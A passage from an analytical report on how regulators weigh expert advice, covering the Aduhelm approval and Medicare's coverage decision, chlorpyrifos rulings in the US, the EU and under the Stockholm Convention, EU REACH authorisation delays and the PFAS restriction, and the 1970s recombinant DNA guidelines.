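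Frequent contact is not improper in itself. The FDA encourages its reviewers to talk to companies, and its internal review found no evidence that the contacts before Biogen applied were "anything but appropriate in this situation". HealthDay's *Congressional Report Slams FDA, Drugmaker Over Approval of Alzheimer's Drug Aduhelm* reports that Biogen quoted this finding in its defence. But the same review found that the collaboration "exceeded the norm in some respects" and that the joint document was inappropriate when the agency's offices disagreed. Excluding the statisticians is more troubling than the number of meetings, because it removed the main internal critics from the group shaping the case for the drug.

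The public meeting contributed to this scrutiny independently of the vote. The joint document made the collaboration visible, and a month later Public Citizen (2020) complained to the FDA that the collaboration had "dangerously compromised" the reviewers' independence, which prompted the internal review. Congress's scrutiny is harder to attribute to the advisers. The two chairs cited the drug's price as well as doubts about its benefit. Their staff made three main recommendations to the FDA, and the two on keeping records of contacts and on joint documents largely repeated what the internal review had proposed in May 2021.

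### How the drug failed

Biogen priced aducanumab at $56,000 a year and had hoped to make it "one of the top pharmaceutical launches of all time". In June 2020 the company projected more than $1 billion in American revenue for 2021, but the drug earned $3 million that year. Two large hospital systems, the Cleveland Clinic and Mount Sinai, declined to give the drug in July 2021, and the health service for military veterans turned it down in August. By November private insurers were also balking at covering it. Biogen cut the price to $28,200 a year, starting in January 2022.

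Medicare, the federal health insurance programme that mainly serves people over 65, was the most important buyer. Biogen expected it to cover more than 85 per cent of the drug's patients. Even after the FDA approves a drug, Medicare can by law pay only for uses that are "reasonable and necessary", which the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) judges separately. At first its local contractors decided claim by claim, but on 12 July 2021, five weeks after the approval, CMS opened a national review on its own initiative.

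CMS announced its decision on 7 April 2022. If the FDA had approved an amyloid antibody on a surrogate endpoint, Medicare would cover it only for patients in a randomised trial. CMS had never before proposed such a trial requirement for a drug. For antibodies approved on direct evidence of benefit, it would accept less strict studies, including registries of patients in ordinary care. Biogen said the decision "effectively denies all Medicare beneficiaries access" (Managed Healthcare Executive's *CMS finalizes narrow Aduhelm Medicare coverage*). Alexander called it wise and said that whether the drug worked was "anybody's guess" (Healio's *Medicare will only cover Aduhelm for patients enrolled in clinical trials* (2022)).

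Within a month Biogen was dismantling most of the drug's sales operation. In February 2024 it took aducanumab off the market, citing financial concerns, and said it would supply existing patients only until that November, according to an update to *Aducanumab Setback* (Gutis, 2020).

### Would payers have refused anyway?

Some direct evidence suggests that the advisers influenced Medicare even though the FDA overrode them. *Medicare Coverage of Monoclonal Antibody Treatments for Alzheimer's Disease* (Arad, Bhuiyan Khan and colleagues, 2022) reports that CMS highlighted the committee's negative vote when it proposed its limits on coverage. CMS has its own outside advisory committee for coverage questions but did not convene it for this review. The FDA panel therefore gave CMS an independent expert judgment of the drug that it would otherwise have lacked, which was useful because CMS was about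 to contradict the FDA.

Cost is the obvious rival explanation. Biogen calculated that the drug could cost Medicare $12 billion a year, and in September 2020, two months before the vote, it expected payers to resist at any price. CMS says it does not consider cost in such reviews (CMS's *National Coverage Analysis (NCA) Tracking Sheet*). But it knew about the potential cost. In November 2021 it announced a 14.5 per cent rise in a standard Medicare premium and attributed about half of it to the money it might need for aducanumab.

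Price alone does not explain the scale of the failure. In September 2020 Biogen told its board that it aimed for more than $1 billion in sales within a year of launch. Its forecasts allowed for some resistance, since its revenue model assumed that the list price would be $55,000 and that payers would restrict the drug's use in moderate Alzheimer's. The company may have been too optimistic, but sales of $3 million were far below its target, and the drug still failed after Biogen halved the price.

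The weakness of the trials is a better rival explanation, because CMS could have reached the same conclusions if the committee had never met. The trials conflicted, and the FDA itself had approved the drug without finding that it helped patients. CMS did its own review of the published trials and found no meaningful improvement in health from any antibody of this type. It also applied its rule to the whole class, including drugs that no FDA committee had voted against. When critics pointed out that Medicare covered cancer and HIV drugs with accelerated approval, CMS replied that far better evidence supported the surrogates for those diseases.

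The vote probably did not cause Medicare's refusal, but it made the refusal easier to defend. If the committee's doubts helped push the FDA towards accelerated approval, they also helped place aducanumab under the stricter half of Medicare's rule. Hospitals and insurers that refused the drug in 2021, before CMS had proposed anything, could also point to a public vote in which none of 11 experts had accepted the main evidence.

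The advice the FDA rejected could have these effects only because the advisers had voted in public and because FDA approval was not enough to sell the drug widely. Few patients could pay $56,000 a year themselves, so sales also depended on whether Medicare and insurers agreed to cover it. A cheap product that people buy with their own money would not have needed that coverage.

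## The pesticide chlorpyrifos: one chemical, three sets of advisers

Chlorpyrifos is an insecticide that American farmers have used since the 1960s on crops such as soybeans, apples and wheat. It was already on sale when researchers began to suspect that it harmed children's brains before birth, so it would stay on sale unless regulators acted. Three sets of advisers, in the United States, in the European Union and under a global treaty, have since examined much of the same evidence. The EU refused to renew the chemical's approval less than six months after its advisers reported. The EPA took almost six years to act on its scientists' conclusion, and a court then overturned the decision.

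### The evidence on children's brains

Chlorpyrifos kills insects by blocking acetylcholinesterase, an enzyme that nerves need to switch off their signals. It blocks the same enzyme in people, and regulators have traditionally based exposure limits on the dose at which this begins. Such limits protect children only if lower doses do no other harm.

Several studies suggested that chlorpyrifos and related insecticides could harm children's brain development. Researchers at Columbia University measured chlorpyrifos in umbilical cord blood from births in New York City and followed the children for years. Those with more exposure before birth had, on average, lower scores for intelligence and working memory, and brain scans showed thinning in parts of the cortex. Two other American studies that followed children from birth linked organophosphates, the chemical family that includes chlorpyrifos,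 to similar problems. But mothers who absorb more insecticide may also live in worse housing or encounter other harmful chemicals, and researchers can only partly adjust for such differences.

### What the American panel objected to

In September 2007 two campaign groups petitioned the EPA to ban chlorpyrifos. American law permits a pesticide residue on food only up to a legal limit, called a tolerance. The EPA may keep a tolerance only if there is a "reasonable certainty" that the residue will cause no harm. If the agency revokes all the tolerances for a pesticide, farmers can no longer use it on food crops.

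The EPA took the science to its Scientific Advisory Panel, which reviews the evidence behind pesticide decisions. The head of the EPA chooses the panel's seven permanent members from lists supplied by two federal research agencies, and the EPA adds specialists for each review. In 2008 the panel judged the Columbia study sound and valuable but advised the EPA to keep using the enzyme to set its limits. In 2012 it agreed with EPA staff that chlorpyrifos had probably played a role in the children's problems, but it still thought the human studies were too limited for calculating a safe dose.

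In 2016 the EPA proposed to make that calculation anyway. Its staff wanted to start from the concentration of chlorpyrifos in cord blood associated with a 2 per cent loss of working memory, then use a computer model to work back to the amount a person could safely take in. Agri-Pulse (2016) reported that the agency had never before replaced its usual approach with studies of people in this way.

The manufacturers' association, CropLife America (2016), opposed convening the panel, but the panel's report that July made many of the same criticisms as the industry. It advised the EPA not to use the Columbia study to set a limit. The study had only one cord blood measurement for each child, and the National Law Review reports that the panel objected that this could not show the source, frequency, duration or size of the exposure. The objection has force because rats excrete most of a dose of chlorpyrifos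 within 48 hours, so a sample at birth may reveal little about exposure months earlier, when much of the brain was forming. Any error in the exposure estimate would also cause an error in the legal limit.

However, the panel agreed that studies of both people and animals pointed to harm at doses below the EPA's existing threshold. The old limit therefore might not protect children, but the proposed new one was based on weak measurements.

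### How criticism of a method became a reason to wait

By then the courts were setting the timetable. The EPA missed a court deadline of November 2011 for answering the petition, then its own target date of February 2014, according to a chronology by the Center for Agricultural and Shale Law at Penn State University. In August 2015 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, called the delay "egregious" and ordered a full response by the end of October. In November the EPA proposed revoking every tolerance because it could not conclude that people's total exposure was safe.

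The EPA under President Obama had proposed the ban, but it then used the panel's 2016 review as a reason to ask for more time. On 29 June, before the panel had reported, it asked the court for another six months, saying that the panel might recommend a "hybrid approach" that would change the agency's analysis. The panel made no such recommendation. The court refused the request and set a final deadline of 31 March 2017.

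In November 2016 the EPA published a revised analysis. In response to the panel, its staff had changed how they estimated the mothers' exposure, but they still relied on the Columbia study. They found that expected residues on most individual food crops exceeded the safety standard.

President Trump took office in January 2017. On 29 March, two days before the deadline, the new EPA head, Scott Pruitt, refused the petition. The agency said more study was needed and put the ban on hold until at least 2022, according to My Backyard News' *VICTORY*. In its announcement, the agency noted that the Scientific Advisory Panel had also expressed concern about data behind the proposed ban.

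The panel's criticism did not support this conclusion. The panel had found that the EPA could not yet calculate a reliable safe dose from the Columbia study, and the law allowed a tolerance only where the agency was reasonably certain of safety. Doubt about both the old limit and the new one was therefore a reason to doubt the existing tolerances. Pruitt could instead treat it as a reason to keep them because they stayed in force while the agency studied the question further.

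Pruitt would probably have refused the petition even without the panel's report. The administration had promised to cut regulation, and the Department of Agriculture opposed the ban. But the report made the refusal easier to justify, because Pruitt could cite the EPA's own advisers as well as farmers and manufacturers.

### Two courts and eleven crops

In 2018 a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel ordered the EPA to ban chlorpyrifos within 60 days. The agency asked for a rehearing, and in July 2019 it rejected the petitioners' objections in a new order, which made the first case moot. The petitioners and a group of states then sued over the new order. In April 2021 the court ruled for them, finding that the EPA had used "one delaying tactic after another" to avoid its duty. Judge Jed Rakoff wrote that the delay had "exposed a generation of American children to unsafe levels of chlorpyrifos" (The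 Intercept, 2021).

The court gave the EPA 60 days to either lower the tolerances to levels it could find safe or revoke them. According to the EPA (2024), it had to do this without taking public comment or gathering more facts. In August 2021, under President Biden, the agency revoked all the tolerances, effective 28 February 2022.

More than 80 growers' groups objected, and they had a good argument based on the EPA's own work. In December 2020 the agency had proposed to keep chlorpyrifos for 11 crops, including soybeans, apples, sugar beet and wheat, in certain states. For that proposal, its staff had gone back to basing the limit on the enzyme and added a tenfold safety margin for children. The growers asked why the agency should ban uses that its own scientists thought it could support. The EPA replied that the law required it to consider exposure from all uses together, and that its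 findings on the 11 crops were not final.

In November 2023 the Eighth Circuit, the appeals court for several farming states in the Midwest, sided with the growers. It held that the EPA had acted arbitrarily by ignoring the option of keeping some tolerances and revoking the rest. The ruling restored all the tolerances.

The growers also have an economic case. In a July 2026 letter published by the Office of Rep. Fischbach (2026), 15 Republican members of Congress told the EPA that alternatives cost much more and work less well against pests such as the soybean aphid and the sugarbeet root maggot, and that farmers have no other chemical for some pests. This is a reason to consider the cost of a ban, but it does not show whether residues are safe, which is the test for a tolerance. The argument from the 2020 proposal is stronger because it concerns safety.

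The 2016 panel also seems to have had a lasting effect. When the EPA used the Columbia study to set its limit, most food crops failed the safety test. When it went back to basing the limit on the enzyme, 11 crops passed. The panel's objection to the calculation using the Columbia study may have helped preserve those uses, although the panel had also warned that limits based on the enzyme might not protect children.

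In December 2024 the EPA proposed to revoke all tolerances except those for the 11 crops, which it expected to cut annual use by 70 per cent compared with the past. Earthjustice, which represents the petitioners, objected in *EPA Proposes Limited Ban on Chlorpyrifos Pesticide* that the agency would not determine until 2026 whether the remaining uses were safe. Manufacturers have agreed to give up the other food uses, according to EPA's *Chlorpyrifos; Tolerance Revocation* (2024), so their concessions have narrowed use more than any rule now in force.

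The wider review of chlorpyrifos has been delayed repeatedly. In October 2024 the EPA planned an interim decision for late 2025 (DTN's *EPA Further Restricts Chlorpyrifos Use* (2024)), but within two months it had moved the date to 2026. The review was still "ongoing" in July 2026, according to the letter from Congress, almost 19 years after the petition. Congress had already moved the legal deadline for reviewing older pesticides from October 2022 to October 2026, and a farm bill under negotiation in December 2026 would postpone it to 2031, according to Common Dreams' *The Farm Bill Deal Is Still a Chemical Industry Wish List* (2026), an opinion article against the bill. A product can stay on the market even if the EPA misses the deadline. As the 2022 date approached, EPA's *Pesticide Registration Review Deadline* (2022) confirmed that farmers could keep using pesticides whose reviews were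 unfinished.

### An approval that expires

The EU approves the active ingredient of a pesticide for a fixed period, after which the manufacturers must show again that it meets the safety criteria. If nobody decides, the approval ends. Most industrial chemicals, which fall under a separate EU law, have no expiry date. For pesticides, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses the science, and the European Commission then decides after the member states vote.

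Chlorpyrifos manufacturers applied in 2013 to renew the chemical's EU approval. Spain, which carried out the first assessment for the EU, delivered its report in July 2017. In April 2019, experts from EFSA and the member states, including two from EFSA's standing pesticides panel, met to discuss the chemical's effects on health. EFSA published their findings that summer in its *Statement on the available outcomes of the human health assessment* (2019).

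The experts could not rule out that chlorpyrifos damages DNA. Spain had asked the manufacturers for a new test to settle the question, but they had not supplied one. Without an answer, EFSA could not set a safe level of exposure, so it could not assess the risk to consumers or farm workers.

On brain development, the experts examined a 1998 study in which a laboratory gave pregnant rats one of three doses of chlorpyrifos. The laboratory reported relevant effects in the pups only at the highest dose. Other scientists later reanalysed its measurements and found that the cerebellum was also smaller, relative to brain weight, at the two lower doses. All but one of the experts accepted that the lowest dose was harmful. The EPA had reviewed the same study in 2000 and seen changes in the brains of female rats at the middle dose.

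Most of the experts thought the Columbia study supported these findings. EFSA did not need to calculate a safe dose from it, so the American panel's main objection did not apply. The manufacturers' missing test helped to end chlorpyrifos's approval in Europe, while uncertainty about the Columbia children's exposure helped to postpone a ban in the United States.

EFSA sent its statement to the Commission on 31 July 2019, concluding that chlorpyrifos did not meet the criteria for approval. The member states voted against renewal on 6 December (AgroPages' *EU ban chlorpyrifos and chlorpyrifos-methyl* (2020)), and the Commission adopted the refusal on 10 January 2020, just over five months after receiving the advice. Any remaining use had to stop by 16 April.

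Here the documents show how the advice fed into the decision. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2020/18* (2020) records that the European Commission asked for the statement because of concerns raised at the April meeting, and that it decided not to wait for the unfinished environmental assessment. The approval was due to expire on 31 January 2020, but the Commission had already extended it more than once, most recently in November 2018, to allow time for the review. Without the experts' findings, it would probably have extended the approval again.

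Expiry therefore does not guarantee that a product leaves the market, but keeping it there requires a formal decision. The EPA, by contrast, could keep chlorpyrifos in use by leaving its review open.

However, the five-month gap makes the EU look faster than it was, because it is counted only from EFSA's report. EFSA had already reviewed the health risks of chlorpyrifos in 2014, after the main Columbia results appeared, and the chemical stayed on the market.

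### The treaty's review committee

The Stockholm Convention is a global treaty against persistent organic pollutants, chemicals that break down slowly, build up in living things and travel far from where people use them. Governments nominate the 31 experts on its review committee. The United States has signed the treaty but never ratified it, so decisions made under it do not bind the EPA.

Any member government can propose a chemical. The committee first checks it against set criteria for persistence, build-up in organisms, long-range travel and harm. It then writes a risk profile to judge whether the chemical is likely to cause enough harm far from its source to warrant global action. If so, the committee assesses possible controls, including their costs and the alternatives, and makes a recommendation. Member governments make the final decision at a conference that normally meets every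 two years.

Scientific uncertainty held up the American decision, but under the treaty a lack of full scientific certainty cannot stop a proposal from going forward at the risk-profile stage. The committee can still ask for more work, as it did for chlorpyrifos. The EU proposed listing chlorpyrifos in 2021, and the committee found in January 2022 that it met the initial criteria. The committee put off a decision on the risk profile that September and adopted the profile in October 2023. In September 2024 it recommended that governments list chlorpyrifos for elimination.

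The conference agreed to the listing in May 2025 but allowed a range of exemptions, mainly for particular pests on particular crops. A country has to register for an exemption, which normally lapses after five years unless the conference extends it. The listing takes effect a year after the UN formally notifies governments. Some countries, including India, a major producer of chlorpyrifos, are bound only by the amendments they choose to ratify.

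Governments rarely list a chemical without the committee's recommendation, so its advice was probably necessary. But the EU had already acted on EFSA's findings when it brought the case to the committee, so the committee's review of the evidence was not fully independent. The committee also had to consider how far chlorpyrifos travels and how long it lasts, which the EPA and EFSA did not have to settle to judge the risk to children.

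### Why the timelines differ

The table starts each timeline when a body first concluded that chlorpyrifos failed the relevant safety test or warranted global action.

| System | First clear finding | First binding action | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | November 2015: the EPA cannot conclude that exposure is safe | August 2021: the EPA revokes all tolerances (a court reverses this in 2023) | 5.8 |
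| European Union | July 2019: EFSA finds that the approval criteria are not met | January 2020: the Commission refuses renewal | 0.4 |
| Stockholm Convention | October 2023: the committee finds that global action is warranted | May 2025: governments agree to list it, with exemptions | 1.6 |

The American gap is about nine years if the count starts instead in 2012, when the panel said chlorpyrifos had probably played a role in the children's problems.

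Scientific disagreement explains some of the difference. The 2016 panel had good reasons to reject the EPA's calculation, and in 2013 the Ninth Circuit had found the agency's pace reasonable because the issue was complex. But the scientists disagreed mostly about how to set a safe dose. The American panel, EFSA's experts and the treaty committee all took the evidence of harm seriously, and none found existing exposure safe.

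The change of government in 2017 explains the refusal better than any new science does, since the EPA's staff had strengthened their case for a ban only four months earlier. It cannot explain the eight years of delay before the 2015 proposal, when the agency left the petition unanswered under Bush and then missed several deadlines under Obama.

The EPA made its 2015 proposal and its 2021 revocation under court orders, which fits the complaint of a campaigner at the Center for Biological Diversity that the agency has never acted boldly on pesticides without a real deadline. But the 2021 order left the agency little time to write a rule that would survive a challenge from growers, and the Eighth Circuit struck the rule down two years later.

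Because chlorpyrifos stayed legal by default, farmers could go on spraying it while the EPA waited for its panel, argued in court or changed its leaders. In the EU, the same delays would have required another extension of the approval.

Yet a default that favours the product does not always lead to a long delay. Chlorpyrifos was also already on sale in California when state regulators published a draft review in August 2018 that recommended listing it as a toxic air contaminant. By October 2019 they had an agreement with manufacturers to end most sales in 2020, and growers had to stop using it after December 2020. California had access to the same studies as the EPA but acted while the EPA was still defending its refusal, so officials' willingness to act on uncertain evidence probably mattered as much as the default.

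## EU chemicals law: opinions on time, decisions late

The EU controls most industrial chemicals, from pigments to metal coatings, through REACH, a 2006 law on the Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals. Unlike a pesticide, whose approval expires, an ordinary industrial chemical can stay on sale until the authorities act against it. When a company asks to keep using a particularly dangerous substance, REACH gives the European Commission three months from receiving the experts' opinions to draft a decision, but the Commission has taken more than 14 months on average.

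### Restriction and authorisation

REACH offers two main ways to control a dangerous chemical. One is a restriction, which bans or limits a substance for everyone who makes, sells or uses it. The authorities have to justify the restriction, and the substance stays in use until the restriction takes effect.

Authorisation begins when the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) identifies a chemical as a "substance of very high concern", for example because it causes cancer, harms fertility or disrupts hormones. The Commission may then add it to a list, and after a set date, known as the sunset date, nobody may sell or use it without permission. To get permission, a company must prove either that it adequately controls the risks, or that the social and economic benefits of continued use outweigh the risks and no suitable alternative exists.

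Two committees of independent experts at ECHA advise on both procedures. The Committee for Risk Assessment examines the danger to health and the environment, and the Committee for Socio-economic Analysis examines costs, benefits and alternatives. After receiving their opinions, the Commission drafts a decision, and representatives of the member states vote on it in the REACH Committee.

These opinions have more legal weight than the votes of the FDA's advisers. The Commission may disagree with them, but EU courts have held that it must first obtain a further opinion from the same committee or other evidence that is at least as strong. According to the European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the risk management of dangerous chemical substances*, the Commission's internal guidelines require staff to follow the opinions in principle, and by 2024 the Commission did not seem to have departed from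 them. The committees have supported almost all the applications so far. The rate at which the Commission agrees with the committees is therefore probably very high, but it does not measure how long companies and the public waited for a decision.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

The European Ombudsman investigates poor administration in EU institutions and can recommend changes but not impose them. In 2022, some respondents to the office's public consultation complained that the Commission took years to act on dangerous chemicals. One environmental group put the median time at 19 months for introducing a restriction and 23 months for adding a substance to the authorisation list, according to Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman questions European Commission on its risk management*.

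Emily O'Reilly, then the Ombudsman, opened an inquiry on her own initiative on 8 June 2023. She focused on companies' applications for authorisation, which make up the largest share of REACH procedures. Her staff asked the Commission for timing data, met its officials twice and inspected the files on a sample of 12 applications.

From the start of REACH to February 2024, the Commission took an average of 14.5 months to present a draft decision, almost five times the legal limit, according to its data. Member states then took more time to discuss the draft and vote. Only 38 of 189 procedures (20 per cent) finished within a year of the committees' opinions, and the slowest took 54 months. Another 31 were still open after more than 18 months, so the figures for finished cases probably understate the delay.

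In October 2024 O'Reilly concluded that the Commission's "systemic failure" to meet the time limit was maladministration. The timing data came from the Commission and covered the whole system, so this finding does not depend on the small sample of files.

The Commission did not dispute the delays but called the three-month limit unrealistic. Its environment and industry departments draft these decisions together. Measures it introduced in 2018 to meet the limit had worked only for uncontroversial cases, and it had also received unexpectedly large batches of applications. Officials said they could not "copy-paste" the committees' opinions, which were sometimes unclear or treated similar applications differently. In some cases they had asked the company for more information and then gone back to the committees.

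Some of this is persuasive, since a sudden rise in applications would slow any office and an unclear opinion takes time to resolve. But the Commission also described a cause that had little to do with science. It told the Ombudsman that member states' positions, and the likelihood that enough of them would support a draft, were "key elements" in how it wrote decisions. Euronews' *EU Ombudsman blasts Commission over chemicals safety* (2024) reports that the Commission in principle avoids holding a vote until it is confident of sufficient support. The Commission was using the drafting period, which has a three-month limit, to negotiate.

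The Commission replied formally on 30 January 2025. It agreed to publish fuller records of REACH Committee meetings, which might show which governments were delaying decisions. It denied being lenient towards companies that had failed to prove their case, but said it had tightened its approach after recent court rulings. O'Reilly's successor, Teresa Anjinho, closed the inquiry on 27 June 2025. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the risk management of dangerous chemical substances* upheld the finding of maladministration because the Commission had presented no clear plan for reducing the delays and had not addressed the recommendation to review its internal procedures.

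### Who gains from a late decision

A company that applies at least 18 months before the sunset date may keep using the substance until the Commission decides, so a late decision extends that use. This reverses the default under authorisation, which is meant to take a dangerous chemical off the market unless a company proves its case.

The company also avoids any conditions that the Commission might attach to an authorisation, such as extra monitoring. Suppose an authorisation would require a factory to spend €600,000 a year on better ventilation and measurement. If the decision comes 11.5 months late, the company saves €575,000. In the meantime, its workers have less protection, and a rival with a safer substitute has to compete with a product that might otherwise have left the market.

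This gives companies a reason to submit weak applications. ECHA's initial check covers only whether "all the boxes have been ticked", in the Commission's words, not whether the information is good enough. After inspecting the 12 files, the European Ombudsman was concerned that in some procedures serious doubts about the company's evidence had continued for too long, when the Commission should have resolved them at the start. She said she could not rule out that some companies were exploiting the system, which is a reasonable suspicion but not evidence that any did so deliberately.

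Delay most benefited companies whose applications should have failed. A company that expects to receive permission may want it quickly, because it can't easily plan investment without knowing whether a process will remain legal. The committees support almost all applications, so most of the use would probably have continued even if the Commission had met its deadline. In those cases, the delay mainly postponed the conditions attached to permission.

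The three-month limit does little to change these incentives because missing it has no automatic consequence; the application stays open and the company keeps operating. If the application lapsed after three months, companies would have a strong reason to send complete information and press for an answer. But that rule would punish companies with good applications when the Commission was slow, and could force factories to stop work because two departments disagreed.

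O'Reilly proposed a milder remedy. The committees would tell the Commission early when an application lacked essential information, and the Commission would promptly dismiss it, ending the company's right to continue. She thought this possible without changing the law. The Commission did not accept prompt dismissal, arguing that companies would sue if it refused them permission after the committees had supported them.

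### The lead chromate pigments

EU courts have also annulled permissions that the Commission granted on the committees' advice. One covered two lead chromate pigments, a yellow and a red for paints and plastics. They contain lead and a form of chromium that can cause cancer. The committees' conclusions were favourable to the application, and the Commission authorised the pigments because it concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks and that no suitable alternative existed.

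Sweden took the Commission to court in 2016. On 7 March 2019 the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, annulled the authorisation. The Commission had accepted the company's information, as assessed by the two committees, without properly considering reliable evidence from member states and others that suitable alternatives were available. The court found that this evidence cast "serious doubts" on the company's analysis.

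The Commission had misapplied the burden of proof. The company had to show that no suitable alternative existed, so serious doubt on that point should have counted against the company. The Commission appealed, and on 25 February 2021 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, upheld the annulment. The Court ruled that the Commission could accept only "negligible" uncertainty about whether a company had met the conditions.

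Sweden therefore waited more than four years for a final ruling. The Commission later changed its position on the pigments. In its January 2025 reply to the Ombudsman, it listed them among seven recent cases in which it had proposed to refuse permission. In two of the other cases, the companies withdrew their applications before the Commission decided.

A second case, on chromium trioxide, shows that a committee can give a warning and still reach a favourable conclusion. Companies use this cancer-causing substance for chrome plating. The risk committee clearly noted in its opinion that the application had too many shortcomings for anyone to assess the level of risk. The committees' conclusions were still positive, and the Commission granted the authorisation. The European Parliament sued, and on 20 April 2023 the Court of Justice annulled the decision because the Commission had not properly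 taken the uncertainty into account.

Both cases would count as agreement in a measure of how often the regulator follows its advisers. For the pigments, the Commission relied on the committees and neglected evidence from elsewhere. For chromium trioxide, it followed the conclusion but gave too little weight to the doubts behind it. The final yes or no in a long opinion may therefore influence a decision more than the opinion's most important warning.

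After these rulings, the Commission risks a lawsuit from the company if it refuses an application that the committees support, and from a member state or the Parliament if it approves one without looking closely at the committees' doubts. This is a good reason to read the opinions carefully, but it does not necessarily justify taking 14 months. The lawsuits also caused delay. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had put all pending applications on hold while it waited for the judgments in these two cases, then needed more time to agree on what they meant. Companies with pending applications could keep using their substances while the courts were making the rules stricter.

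### PFAS: one proposal for thousands of chemicals

The Commission told the Ombudsman that authorisation had become too burdensome, especially for widely used substances, and that it was increasingly choosing restrictions instead. One restriction can cover a whole industry, whereas authorisation may require a separate decision for each company. But restrictions move much of the work of proving a case back to the authorities and can also take years.

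The largest current example is the proposed restriction on PFAS, a family of synthetic chemicals often called "forever chemicals" because they break down extremely slowly. They repel water and grease and withstand heat, so they are useful in products from frying pans and rainwear to medical devices and semiconductors. About 10,000 exist, and industry makes and uses more than 1,400 of them, according to *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS ("Ewigkeitschemikalien")* (2026), a report by the European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor. Studies have linked some PFAS to cancer and reduced fertility. *EU failing to protect consumers from 'forever chemicals'* (Huppe, 2026) reports estimates that put the associated healthcare costs in Europe at between €52 billion and €84 billion a year.

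The auditors found that restricting a single PFAS in the EU takes five years on average. Manufacturers then often replace it with another PFAS, which may be harmful too. REACH was supposed to prevent companies from selling chemicals without safety data, but the auditors concluded that this principle had largely not been applied to PFAS in practice. Authorities are unlikely to catch up if they have to assess thousands of poorly studied chemicals one at a time.

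Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden therefore proposed restricting the whole PFAS family at once, as Freyr Solutions' *European Union advances PFAS restriction proposal* describes. The timeline below also draws on *Universal PFAS Restriction* by Blue Frog Scientific and *Support for EU-wide PFAS restriction with targeted derogations* by CMS, two firms that advise companies on chemicals law.

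| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 2021 | The five countries formally register their intention to propose a restriction |
| January 2023 | They submit the proposal |
| March to September 2023 | ECHA holds a public consultation |
| 2 March 2026 | The risk committee adopts its final opinion |
| 10 March 2026 | The socio-economic committee agrees a draft opinion |
| 19 November 2026 | The socio-economic committee adopts its final opinion |

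Both committees concluded that existing rules do not control the risks well enough. The socio-economic committee supports a ban with exceptions where they are justified and time to develop alternatives, according to ECOticias' *La Agencia Europea de Sustancias y Mezclas Químicas (ECHA) respalda la restricción* (2026). The risk committee wants companies that benefit from an exception to limit their emissions. Its recommendations include a PFAS management plan for each site, labels for consumers and reports of emissions to ECHA, according to the law firm CMS. Both committees also consider the restriction enforceable, although some details may need further guidance, according to *ECHA experts back EU-wide restriction of PFAS “forever chemicals”* (2026) by EEB, a network of environmental groups that supports the restriction.

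In this case most of the delay came before the Commission received the advice. The committees took almost four years from the proposal to the last opinion. The auditors attributed this to the proposal's exceptional breadth and complexity, which is plausible because the experts had to consider nearly every industry that uses PFAS. But the wait also had drawbacks. Since the five countries made their proposal, the EU has not begun any other new procedure to restrict PFAS, and some member states have introduced stricter rules of their own.

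The committees are probably not the reason the EU wants to restrict PFAS. National governments asked the Commission in 2019 for a plan to eliminate non-essential uses, the European Parliament pressed for a rapid phase-out in 2020, and that October the Commission promised to end all uses except essential ones. The committees' opinions came more than five years later. Their support makes a ban easier to defend, and a clear rejection would have made it much harder to adopt. But their advice is more likely to affect which uses are exempt, for how long and on what conditions. Those details could matter more to a maker of medical devices or semiconductors than the general ban.

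By early December 2026 the EU had not adopted the restriction. ECHA planned to send both opinions to the Commission before the end of the year, after which the Commission would write a proposal and the member states would vote. Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026) reported that new legislation was expected in early 2027, while Jornal de Brasília's *Comitê da UE defende restrições aos chamados “químicos eternos”* (2026) reported only that a proposal was due in 2027. The second account is safer, because governments still have to agree on the exceptions. The auditors want the Commission and ECHA to speed up the decision on PFAS by 2027, and to streamline the EU's procedures for acting against harmful PFAS by 2029. If the Commission again delays the vote until it is sure of enough support, governments that want longer exceptions can delay the restriction by withholding support.

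## Recombinant DNA: advisers who wrote the rules

In July 1974 eleven American scientists asked their colleagues around the world to put off certain gene-splicing experiments until someone had assessed the risks. There was no accident and Congress passed no law, but within two years researchers at American universities had to follow detailed safety rules, drafted largely by scientists, or risk losing federal money.

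### From a letter to binding rules

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined together from different sources. In a typical experiment, a researcher cuts open a plasmid (a small loop of bacterial DNA), inserts a gene from another species and puts the loop back into a bacterium, which copies the new gene whenever it divides. Drug makers later used the technique, first reported in 1972, to create bacteria that produce human insulin. But the usual host was *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut and can exchange genes with bacteria that cause disease.

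Biologists at a 1973 conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to consider the dangers of recombinant DNA. The Academy formed a committee under Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist. In a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), the committee asked scientists to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The committee acknowledged that it was worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk". It also called for an international meeting and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of this research, to set up an advisory committee to write guidelines.

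Many scientists protested, but the pause was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Researchers had not needed permission for these experiments, so without the letter they could have gone ahead while officials considered the risks. Agreeing to wait gave them a reason to want rules quickly, whereas the makers of chlorpyrifos could keep selling it for as long as the EPA delayed.

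NIH created the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) in October 1974. The following February, about 150 people from 15 countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether the pause should end. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reported the participants' view that most of the work should proceed, with precautions matched to the estimated risk of each experiment. They still wanted to defer a few experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. They also backed a new precaution, biological containment, which meant using bacteria and plasmids that could barely survive outside the laboratory. The standards were to be strictest at first and to change as scientists learned more about the risks.

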